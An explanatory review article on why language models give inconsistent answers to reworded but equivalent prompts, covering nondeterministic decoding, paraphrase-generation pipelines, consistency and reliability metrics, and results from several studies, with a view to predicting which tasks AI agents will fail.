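# Inconsistent answers to equivalent prompts, and predicting which tasks are hard for AI agents

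## One problem in different words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another that means the same. Researchers study this inconsistency partly because it casts doubt on test scores based on a single wording, and partly because it might help predict where a model will fail. Such predictions would be most useful for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out requests instead of only replying to them, because a warning before the work starts could prevent a serious failure.

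Take an invented example. A model receives one arithmetic problem in three forms.

- Original: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, then sells 50 rolls. How many rolls remain?"
- Reworded: "Having sold 50 rolls, how many does a baker still have out of the 6 trays of 12 that she filled?"
- Reformatted: "Baker's rolls. Trays filled: 6. Rolls per tray: 12. Rolls sold: 50. Rolls remaining: ?"

The correct answer is 22 each time. The model answers 22 for the original and the reformatted problem, but 72, the number of rolls the baker made, for the reworded one. If a test contained only one version, the model's score would depend on which one it was. The three answers also don't show whether the model has trouble with sentences that mention the sale first, or made a one-time mistake and would answer 22 on a second attempt.

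### What counts as the same problem

Equivalent versions are prompts (the text a model receives) that differ in wording or layout but ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer, like the baker's three forms. Real models can give conflicting responses to such versions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, on paraphrased questions. On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% in the original wording, and a majority vote over all the wordings scored almost the same, 93.6%. Yet its responses to the different wordings conflicted on about 15% of the problems.

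Some other changes to a prompt look similar but test something else. If the baker fills 7 trays of 15 rolls, the problem becomes a template variant, with the same structure but new numbers, and the answer changes to 55. A model can fail it just because the multiplication is harder. If the problem gains the sentence "Her oven is 9 years old", the answer stays at 22, but the model now has an irrelevant number to ignore, so a failure may show that it is easily distracted rather than sensitive to phrasing. Faghih and colleagues cite the 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic as evidence that small symbolic changes and irrelevant clauses cause large swings in performance.

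An adversarial attack differs from ordinary paraphrasing in that the attacker searches for a prompt that makes the model fail, sometimes trying hundreds of candidates. The prompt they find may even have the same meaning as the original. But a failure found by search shows how badly the model does on the worst wording, whereas paraphrases written without regard to the model's answers give some idea of how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

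### Why the same prompt can give two answers

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the cycle. The model processes all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

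p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In their worked example, a customer-service system chooses among four continuations: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at temperature T = 1 give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 0.453. At T = 1, a sampling decoder, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, would choose something other than looking up the order in about 36 runs out of 100. Each chosen token becomes input for the next step, so one early difference can change everything after it.

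The same cycle explains how rewording a problem can change the answer. The scores depend on every token in the prompt, so a reworded problem starts the calculation from different numbers, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that both calculations end at the same answer. Even a tiny change can matter. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which GPT-3.5 sorted a question into a different category after a grammatical article was added to the description of one category.

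Even with the temperature set to zero, a model's output often depends on more than the prompt. Zero temperature would literally mean dividing by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This should remove chance from the output. The variation starts with arithmetic, because computers store numbers to limited precision and the order of an addition can therefore affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

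*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches that grow and shrink with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. This differs from the common explanation, which is that the order changes because parallel processors finish their work unpredictably. An identical batch would give an identical result, but users can't control who else is sending requests. The differences are in the last digits of the scores, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they are enough to change the winning token when the top two scores nearly tie.

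Thinking Machines ran the test on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and the temperature at zero. A thousand runs produced 80 distinct texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller Qwen model, they took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes another remedy, storing the model in 16-bit numbers but calculating in 32-bit ones. Most commercial services promise neither remedy, so a tester should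 probably assume only that runs at temperature zero are "quasi-deterministic", as Errica and colleagues describe their own.

Two texts can differ and both be right, as the two birthplaces show. A flip is narrower than a difference in text, because the answer must change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two equivalent versions. Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated attempts at the same prompt. A single observed flip may be only run-to-run variation that coincided with a change of wording. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to rule this out, but they ran GPT-4.1 on its provider's servers, where batch effects can change the output even at a temperature of zero. Chance may therefore account for some of the 15%.

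A stable weakness is a failure that recurs on repeated runs and can be predicted for new items of the same kind. By this demanding standard, the baker's problem reveals a stable weakness only if the model misses the reworded version on most attempts and also misses new problems, about buses or library books, that mention the subtraction first. Psychologists who design tests make a similar distinction between test-retest reliability, which concerns repeated use of one test, and parallel-forms reliability, which concerns different versions that should measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies this distinction to current models.

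Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to its prompt is chance, and the share varies greatly between models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested two models by varying the worked examples in the prompt but not its wording. Changing the examples altered 11.4% of GPT-5.5's judgments, but repeating an unchanged prompt altered 9.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.8% and 1.5%. Judged by the first figure alone, GPT-5.5 would seem more sensitive to its examples, but most of its changes were random.

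The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score, from images, how far a recorded attempt at a task has progressed. Their scores varied much more across paraphrases of the instruction (average standard deviation 0.52) than across ten repeated calls (0.09). In *SCHEDBench* (2026), which sets scheduling problems in plain language, paraphrasing moved the error rate clearly beyond noise for only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Reordering the constraints had a more visible effect than paraphrasing.

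### From language software to agents

This kind of software testing is older than chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the "invariance test" from software engineering. The test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then counts how often the output changes anyway, so it needs no answer key. In tests on tweets about airlines, swapping one place name for another changed the result of Google's commercial sentiment analysis tool in 20.8% of cases, and of Microsoft's in 7.0%. A year later, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested factual recall using 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as the one between a programme and the channel that first showed it. BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, gave the same answer to both phrasings in 61.1% of pairs. Neither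 result describes a current system. Later work tested how models sort texts into categories (Errica and colleagues) and then how they write free-form answers (Faghih and colleagues). Inconsistency matters more in agents because they can act on their answers.

An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. In each round of the loop Hydari and Iqbal describe, the scaffold assembles the goal, the conversation so far, stored material and a list of tools into a prompt. The model writes tokens, which the scaffold converts into an action, such as a database query. The tool returns a result, and the scaffold adds it to the record before the next round. A few tokens can determine whether a query fetches only customers marked "active" or also those marked "pending", and every later step builds on the resulting list. Agents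 also vary for reasons outside the model. A live database can change between two attempts, so a repeated run is the same experiment only if the tester keeps the environment fixed.

Task difficulty means how likely a given agent, or a population of agents, is to fail a task. It depends on both the task and the agent. The same task may be easier for the same model with a better search tool, which is why some researchers estimate ability and difficulty together, using a statistical method called item response theory.

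### Two questions

Failures across different wordings of a problem may reveal a stable weakness or only chance, and deciding which means explaining results we already have. A second question is whether known failures can show which new tasks will be hard. Answering it requires a forecast, which needs its own score.

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, and someone has rated each task's risk of failure beforehand.

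| Task | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | failure |
| B | 0.4 | failure |
| C | 0.6 | success |
| D | 0.2 | success |

There are four ways to pair a failure with a success. Task A outranks C and D, and B outranks D but not C. The predictor therefore orders three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score depends only on order, so halving every predicted risk would leave it at 0.75, even though the risks would then mean something different to anyone deciding whether to run the agent.

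The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no, because a weakness can be perfectly stable but too rare to be useful. For example, an agent might always fail when a request contains a date written with the day before the month. Suppose it fails 20 of 50 tasks, and only one of those 20 contains such a date. A predictor that flags this one task and gives the other 49 the same score raises no false alarms, but its AUROC is only 0.525 because the other 19 failures are tied with the 30 successes.

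Disagreement between wordings can also fail as a warning sign because a model may get every version wrong. If a model has the same independent chance p of solving each version, it gets exactly one of two versions right with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 0.18 for both an easy problem with p = 0.9 and a very hard one with p = 0.1. Elazar and colleagues tested an extreme case, a baseline that always named the most common answer for a relation. It was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

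The link may be even looser for agents. An agent can fail because the job takes many steps, a tool returns an error or a file is missing, and these causes may have nothing to do with how the user phrased the request. A predictor that used only the length of the job might rank tasks by difficulty quite well for an agent with no stable weakness to wording.

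## How equivalent versions are made and disagreement is scored

A flip is evidence that a model is inconsistent only if the two wordings ask for the same thing. Checking every pair by hand is slow, so researchers often have language models do the rewording and most of the checking. Faghih and colleagues describe one such procedure step by step, along with measures for scoring the answers.

### From one question to a set of wordings

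GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, rewrites a question from an existing test under instructions to keep its meaning, intent and sentiment. Each request includes a cue so that the paraphrases differ. Some cues call for structural changes, such as reordering clauses or swapping in safe synonyms. Others set a formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive tone.

A filter then removes near copies. It divides the number of words a paraphrase shares with the original by the number of words in the shorter text, and discards any paraphrase that scores 0.8 or more. In the baker's problem, it would discard "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 50. How many rolls remain?", which shares 16 of its 17 words with the original and scores 0.94. It would keep the version that begins "Having sold 50 rolls", which shares only 9 words and scores 0.53.

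Next, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the original and the paraphrase have the same meaning, with no constraint added or removed, and answers YES or NO. The last automatic check uses a different model, BART-large-MNLI, to estimate whether each text follows from the other, a relation called entailment. The check runs in both directions because a paraphrase that leaves out information can still follow from the original. "A baker fills some trays with rolls and sells 50" follows from the original problem, but the original doesn't follow from it because the numbers of trays and rolls per tray are missing. A paraphrase must score at least 0.75 in both directions.

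Finally, five people read about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged whether the two questions in each pair "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school arithmetic).

### Where the meaning can drift

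GPT-4.1-mini both writes the paraphrases and runs the automatic checks on them, so it may miss its own mistakes. Entailment is a relation between statements, and applying it to questions is a stretch. A change of tone can also add a hint, as in "Surely the baker has some rolls left?" Arithmetic problems may be affected most, because one small word can determine a quantity. If a paraphrase says the baker fills "6 trays with 12 rolls" and leaves out "each", a reader could reasonably take 12 as the total.

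Paraphrases that drift in meaning affect some measures much more than others. Suppose a perfect model answers 100 questions in nine wordings each, and for ten of the questions, one paraphrase has drifted so far that its correct answer no longer matches the answer key. The model is marked wrong on 10 of 900 answers, so its average accuracy is 98.9%, and a majority vote over the wordings gets every question right. But if a question counts only when all nine answers are marked correct, the model appears to answer only 90 questions reliably.

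Annotators in the GSM8K audit rejected 7.6% of the paraphrases they saw, which the description suggests had already passed the filters. If so, and if the rejected paraphrases were spread at random across sets averaging 8.44 paraphrases each, about half of the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49). Most of the rejected paraphrases can't have changed the answer, because GPT-4.1's responses conflicted on only about 15% of the sets, but drift could still explain a sizeable part of that 15%.

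To test whether a stricter filter would change their results, Faghih and colleagues required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each GSM8K paraphrase. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. They then recalculated how often a model's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer. The stricter filter made almost no difference for two small models, with the rate going from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen 3 0.6B and from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, but that seems too generous for stronger models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.66% to 1.35%. The stricter sets were a little smaller, at 7.3 paraphrases per question, which may explain some of the fall. Still, a strong model makes so few real errors that a handful of faulty paraphrases can account for most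 of its score.

The paper calls its figures conservative lower bounds because real users phrase things in more varied ways than the filters allow. But drift inflates the figures, and so does the overlap filter, which removes the mildest rewordings. The rate for ordinary users could therefore be higher or lower than the paper reports.

### What to count

Each response needs a label before disagreements can be counted. In the mathematics sets, the label depends on the final answer, with 0.25 and 1/4 treated as the same number. In the factual sets, four language models label each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label stands only if at least three agree, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This requirement probably explains why, of 511 TruthfulQA questions, only 405 remain in GPT-4.1's results and 343 in Qwen 3 0.6B's. The two models' scores therefore don't cover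 exactly the same questions.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. A model answers four questions in five wordings each, the original included.

| Question | Original wording | Right answers out of 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 5 | right |
| 2 | right | 4 | right |
| 3 | right | 2 | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | wrong |

The measures of Faghih and colleagues then come out as follows.

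| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | questions right in the original wording | 3 of 4, 75% |
| Average accuracy | responses right, over all wordings | 11 of 20, 55% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | questions whose most common label is right | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Mismatch rate | questions whose original label differs from the most common one | 1 of 4, 25% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | of those right in the original, the share with a wrong majority | 1 of 3, 33% |
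| Flip rate, wrong to right | of those wrong in the original, the share with a right majority | 0 of 1, 0% |
| Conflicting sets | questions with at least two different labels | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | questions with any right answer | 3 of 4, 75% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | questions with no wrong answer | 1 of 4, 25% |

The reliability gap is the difference between the last two rows, here 50 percentage points. A conventional test would report only the 75% in the top row.

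The flip rates in this scheme compare the result on the original wording with the majority result, so they leave out some flips. On question 2, a single rewording fails but the majority is still right, so the flip rate doesn't include that flip. The share of conflicting sets includes question 2, but gives it the same weight as question 3, where the model fails more often than not.

The five wrong answers to question 4 could be the same number five times or five different numbers, and both cases look perfectly stable if answers are labelled only "right" or "wrong". Measuring answer agreement distinguishes them, so for the mathematics sets Faghih and colleagues also calculate the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different results. This chance is 1 − Σ p_l², where p_l is the share of wordings with label l. For Llama 3 8B on MATH-500, it is 0.11 if the labels are right and wrong, but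 0.45 if every distinct number is its own label. Most of that model's instability came from moving between different wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the two figures are 0.03 and 0.05.

The choice of labels can change the majority. If the three wrong answers to question 3 were three different numbers, a vote on the numbers themselves would select the right answer, which occurs twice, and majority-vote accuracy would be 75% instead of 50%.

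### Thirteen models on four datasets

The 13 models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3 from Alibaba. The Qwen 3 models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. All 13 came out in 2025 or earlier, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

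Overall accuracy changed little. In 42 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy over all wordings was within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference, 7.3 points, was for Qwen 3 1.7B on MATH-500. Results on individual questions were much less stable, as these selected figures show (all in percent).

| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | Conflicting sets |
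|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 23.3 | 27.1 |

These results are for the models' standard mode, without long reasoning before the answer. The highest mismatch rate in this mode is 23.3%, in the last row, though it comes from only 129 questions. The highest share of conflicting sets is 47.6%, for the same model on GSM8K.

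Accuracy can stay level while answers change because gains and losses cancel out. The published rates imply that, of 1,040 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1 got 45 right in the original wording but not by majority vote, and 46 right by majority vote but not in the original wording. Accuracy therefore rose by one question, although 91 changed between correct and not correct. In about 54 other mismatches, the label changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

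Qwen 3 1.7B gave conflicting responses to 47.2% of SimpleQA questions, but it answered only 2.4% of them correctly in any wording. Nearly all of its conflicts were between answering wrongly and declining to answer. They are useful for measuring how consistently a model declines, but they aren't flips between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, where answers are labelled right or wrong, Qwen 3 0.6B's similar figure of 47.6% does mean that the model can often solve a problem in one wording and not in another.

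The published shares of conflicting sets also seem to exclude the original wording. If the sets included it, every mismatch would create a conflict, so the share could not be lower than the mismatch rate. But for Qwen 3 0.6B on SimpleQA, the share is 8.2% and the mismatch rate is 9.1%. A separate breakdown in the paper suggests that adding the original would raise GPT-4.1's share on SimpleQA from about 30% to 39%.

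On GSM8K, every model did worse on average over all wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Paraphrases that drifted in meaning would lower every model's score, since no model can recover a quantity that a paraphrase has lost. Memorization would also lower scores on the new wordings, if the models had been trained on the original problems. Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because rewording also helps. A majority vote over the wordings solved 22.4% of the GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording.

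Larger Qwen 3 models generally answered more consistently than smaller ones. Writing out long reasoning before answering also improved consistency on average, but not on every dataset. For Qwen 3 32B, the mismatch rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA rate also rose for three of the other five model sizes, including the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, where it went from 9.1% to 28.4%, the highest rate in the study. Reasoning may make answers more consistent when a model can work them out, but help little when it has to recall a fact.

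### Reading the reliability gap

For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the paper gives accuracy on all wordings as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, and there are similar discrepancies for other models on both mathematics sets. The tables for the factual sets agree, so the gaps below come from those. Gaps are in percentage points, and other values are in percent.

| Model | SimpleQA: at least one | SimpleQA: all | Gap | TruthfulQA: at least one | TruthfulQA: all | Gap |
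|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 7.6 | 23.4 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.8 | 2.1 | 12.7 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.7 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 63.0 | 16.9 | 46.1 |

On TruthfulQA, the gap is at least 27 points for all 13 models in their standard mode. But a gap can be small simply because a model knows almost none of the answers, as with Qwen 3 4B, whose gap on SimpleQA is only 3.8 points. Gaps tend to be widest for models of moderate accuracy, which have the most room both to gain and to lose.

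The gap also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Adding a wording cannot lower the share of questions the model gets right on at least one wording, and it cannot raise the share it gets right on all of them. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each wording correctly, two wordings give shares of 96% and 64%, a gap of 32 points. Nine wordings give almost 100% and 13%, a gap of 87 points for the same model. Gaps from studies that use different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable. Chance alone can also produce a large gap, as in this example, and only repeated runs of each wording could rule that out.

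Faghih and colleagues treat accuracy on at least one wording as a measure of knowledge that a model has but can't reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is open-ended, such as the name of a capital city. This argument is less convincing for questions with few plausible answers, especially when the model gets eight or nine attempts.

Seven models also had to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, to test whether they could use this hidden knowledge. Six gave more correct answers, but most also declined less often and made more mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 did better, gaining 2.4 points with almost no increase in errors, but this is modest compared with the roughly 11 points it would gain if every question it answered correctly in at least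 one wording counted as correct.

### Measures without an answer key

All the accuracy measures need to know which answer is right. A company that uses a model to sort incoming messages may have no such record, and Errica and colleagues designed a measure for this case. They reword the instruction, such as "sort this message into one of the following categories", and leave the message itself alone. For each message, p(c) is the share of rewordings under which the model chooses category c. With C categories, the sensitivity for that message is

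S = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

which is 0 if the category never changes and 1 if the model spreads its choices evenly. Suppose there are two categories, "refund" and "delivery", and ten rewordings. A message that the model labels "refund" nine times has a sensitivity of 0.47, and one that it labels "refund" five times has a sensitivity of 1.

A companion measure, consistency, compares two messages from the same category. It is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. For these two messages, both differences are 0.4, so the consistency is 0.6. High consistency with noticeable sensitivity suggests that a poor wording causes the same mistakes throughout a category, and that a better instruction may fix many of them at once. Unlike sensitivity, consistency requires the true categories.

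Errica and colleagues ranked questions by how sensitive Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, was to rewording. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity all concerned dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" They then added a sentence to the instruction saying that such questions belong to the category "Number". Across 30 rewordings for each of the ten, correct classifications rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Because these were the most extreme cases, any change might have produced some improvement. A new set of date questions would have been a better test.

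Neither measure can detect a model that keeps making the same mistake. A model that labels every message "refund" has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, the best possible scores, while getting every delivery message wrong. Both measures also require a fixed list of categories, so they can't be applied directly to free-form answers.

Opinion questions have no right answers, so models can be scored only on how stable their answers are. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-validated paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B changed their answers more often.

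### Changes in probability and in accuracy

A model can give the same answer to two wordings and be much less sure of it in one of them. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that registers this. The tester collects the model's response to each of N wordings, then checks how probable each response would have been under every other wording. If y_j is the response to wording x_j and L_j is its length in tokens, the index for one question is

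ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1 / L_j) × |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

Suppose "22" is a single token and the model gives it as the answer to two versions of the baker's problem, with probability 0.95 for one and 0.55 for the other. Each comparison gives |ln(0.55 / 0.95)| ≈ 0.55, so ψ is 0.55. Every measure in the previous sections would show no difference. The index can also distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that produces a new one each time, which accuracy can't do.

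To compute the index, the tester must be able to obtain the probability of any given text, which many commercial services don't provide. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of wordings, so the main experiments, with 21 versions of each question, require 420 comparisons per question between different wordings. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the index can be high even when two responses mean the same thing in different words. "She has 22 left" and "22 rolls remain" are both right, but one may be improbable under the wording that produced the other. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the answer flipped, or even that its meaning changed.

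Their main experiments used eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo families. In a further comparison on a multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was more sensitive than the 1-billion one, whereas larger Qwen 3 models were steadier. The two studies used different models and different measures, so they don't show which of these explains the difference.

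*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) instead uses the spread of a model's accuracies across wordings. Each multiple-choice question appears in three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a paraphrase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. The standard deviation of the three resulting accuracies indicates how much the wording matters for that question. The final score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so a score one point higher means half the average spread. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scores 2.19, equivalent to an average standard deviation of 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 3.43, or 0.09.

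A model can be equally accurate on every wording of a question and still give different answers. If it gets four of the eight option orders right in every wording, its spread is zero, even if it fails on different orders each time. A model also scores better if it fails uniformly across wordings. On mathematics questions, Mistral 7B was right only 34.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 73.8%, but Mistral had the better XParaCon, 2.73 against 1.92.

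In Choi's test, the paraphrasing models saw the correct answer, which could have influenced their wording. The evidence that the paraphrases are good is that Llama 3.1 8B was about equally accurate on all three wordings. But similar averages can hide changes to individual questions, and on mathematics its accuracy was 5.9 points lower on the Gemini wording than on the original. The test also keeps only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was already inconsistent, about 24% of the eligible general knowledge questions and 39% of the mathematics ones, so the scores don't measure how often models are inconsistent on ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest XParaCon of all ten untuned models on both subjects, partly because the questions were chosen for its inconsistency.

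## Which changes of wording change the answer, and why

A prompt can change in punctuation, vocabulary, the order of its parts, framing or, in mathematics, notation. Some of these changes hardly affect a model's answers, but others seem to halve its accuracy. Part of that loss can come from grading software that marks correct answers wrong.

### Layout and separators

Formatting changes that a human reader would barely notice can change a model's score substantially. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of a prompt and varied only the capitalization of labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the style of list numbering. For example, "Passage: ... || Answer: ..." could become "PASSAGE: ..." and "ANSWER: ..." on separate lines. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice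 tasks, they calculated the spread, the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst.

The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, but that was an extreme case. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56. Like the reliability gap, the spread can only grow as the tester adds formats. Even modest spreads can affect comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least as much.

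In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but this 46-point spread depends heavily on the question mark. GPT-4o's average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of only about 5.7 points without the question mark.

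Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests record the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than the answer it writes. This can be misleading if the model was about to begin with "The correct answer is". In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a judge, a second model that decides whether each written answer matches the right one. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format.

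On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the probability method. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is too wide for that standard deviation and is probably a typo for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template ranks the models the same way, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

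Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their human annotations give reason for caution. Annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, and correctness changed at least once across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. The figure ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, since each template was run only once. Still, better scoring seems to have removed most of the swings in average accuracy while leaving many flips on individual questions, which cancel out in the average.

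*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also points to scoring as a cause. It compared five output formats using 140,000 responses from four models. Differences in accuracy between the formats largely followed differences in how often software could extract any answer from the response.

### Vocabulary and sentence structure

Rewording an instruction can also break the format of a model's reply without changing the model's decision. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a standard text format for data. They wrote the instruction in four ways, varying synonyms and sentence structure but not the requirements, and ran each version three times. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage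 of replies that contained usable JSON.

| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Llama and Qwen often chose the same category for more than 90% of the items even when far fewer of their replies were valid JSON. No rewording was bad for every model. The second rewording hurt Llama, barely affected Qwen and greatly improved Olmo. Replies were limited to 150 tokens, so a wording that prompted a model to explain itself first may have left it too few tokens to finish the JSON.

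In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions instead, using GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests. They put these to 34 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the strongest of which were Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

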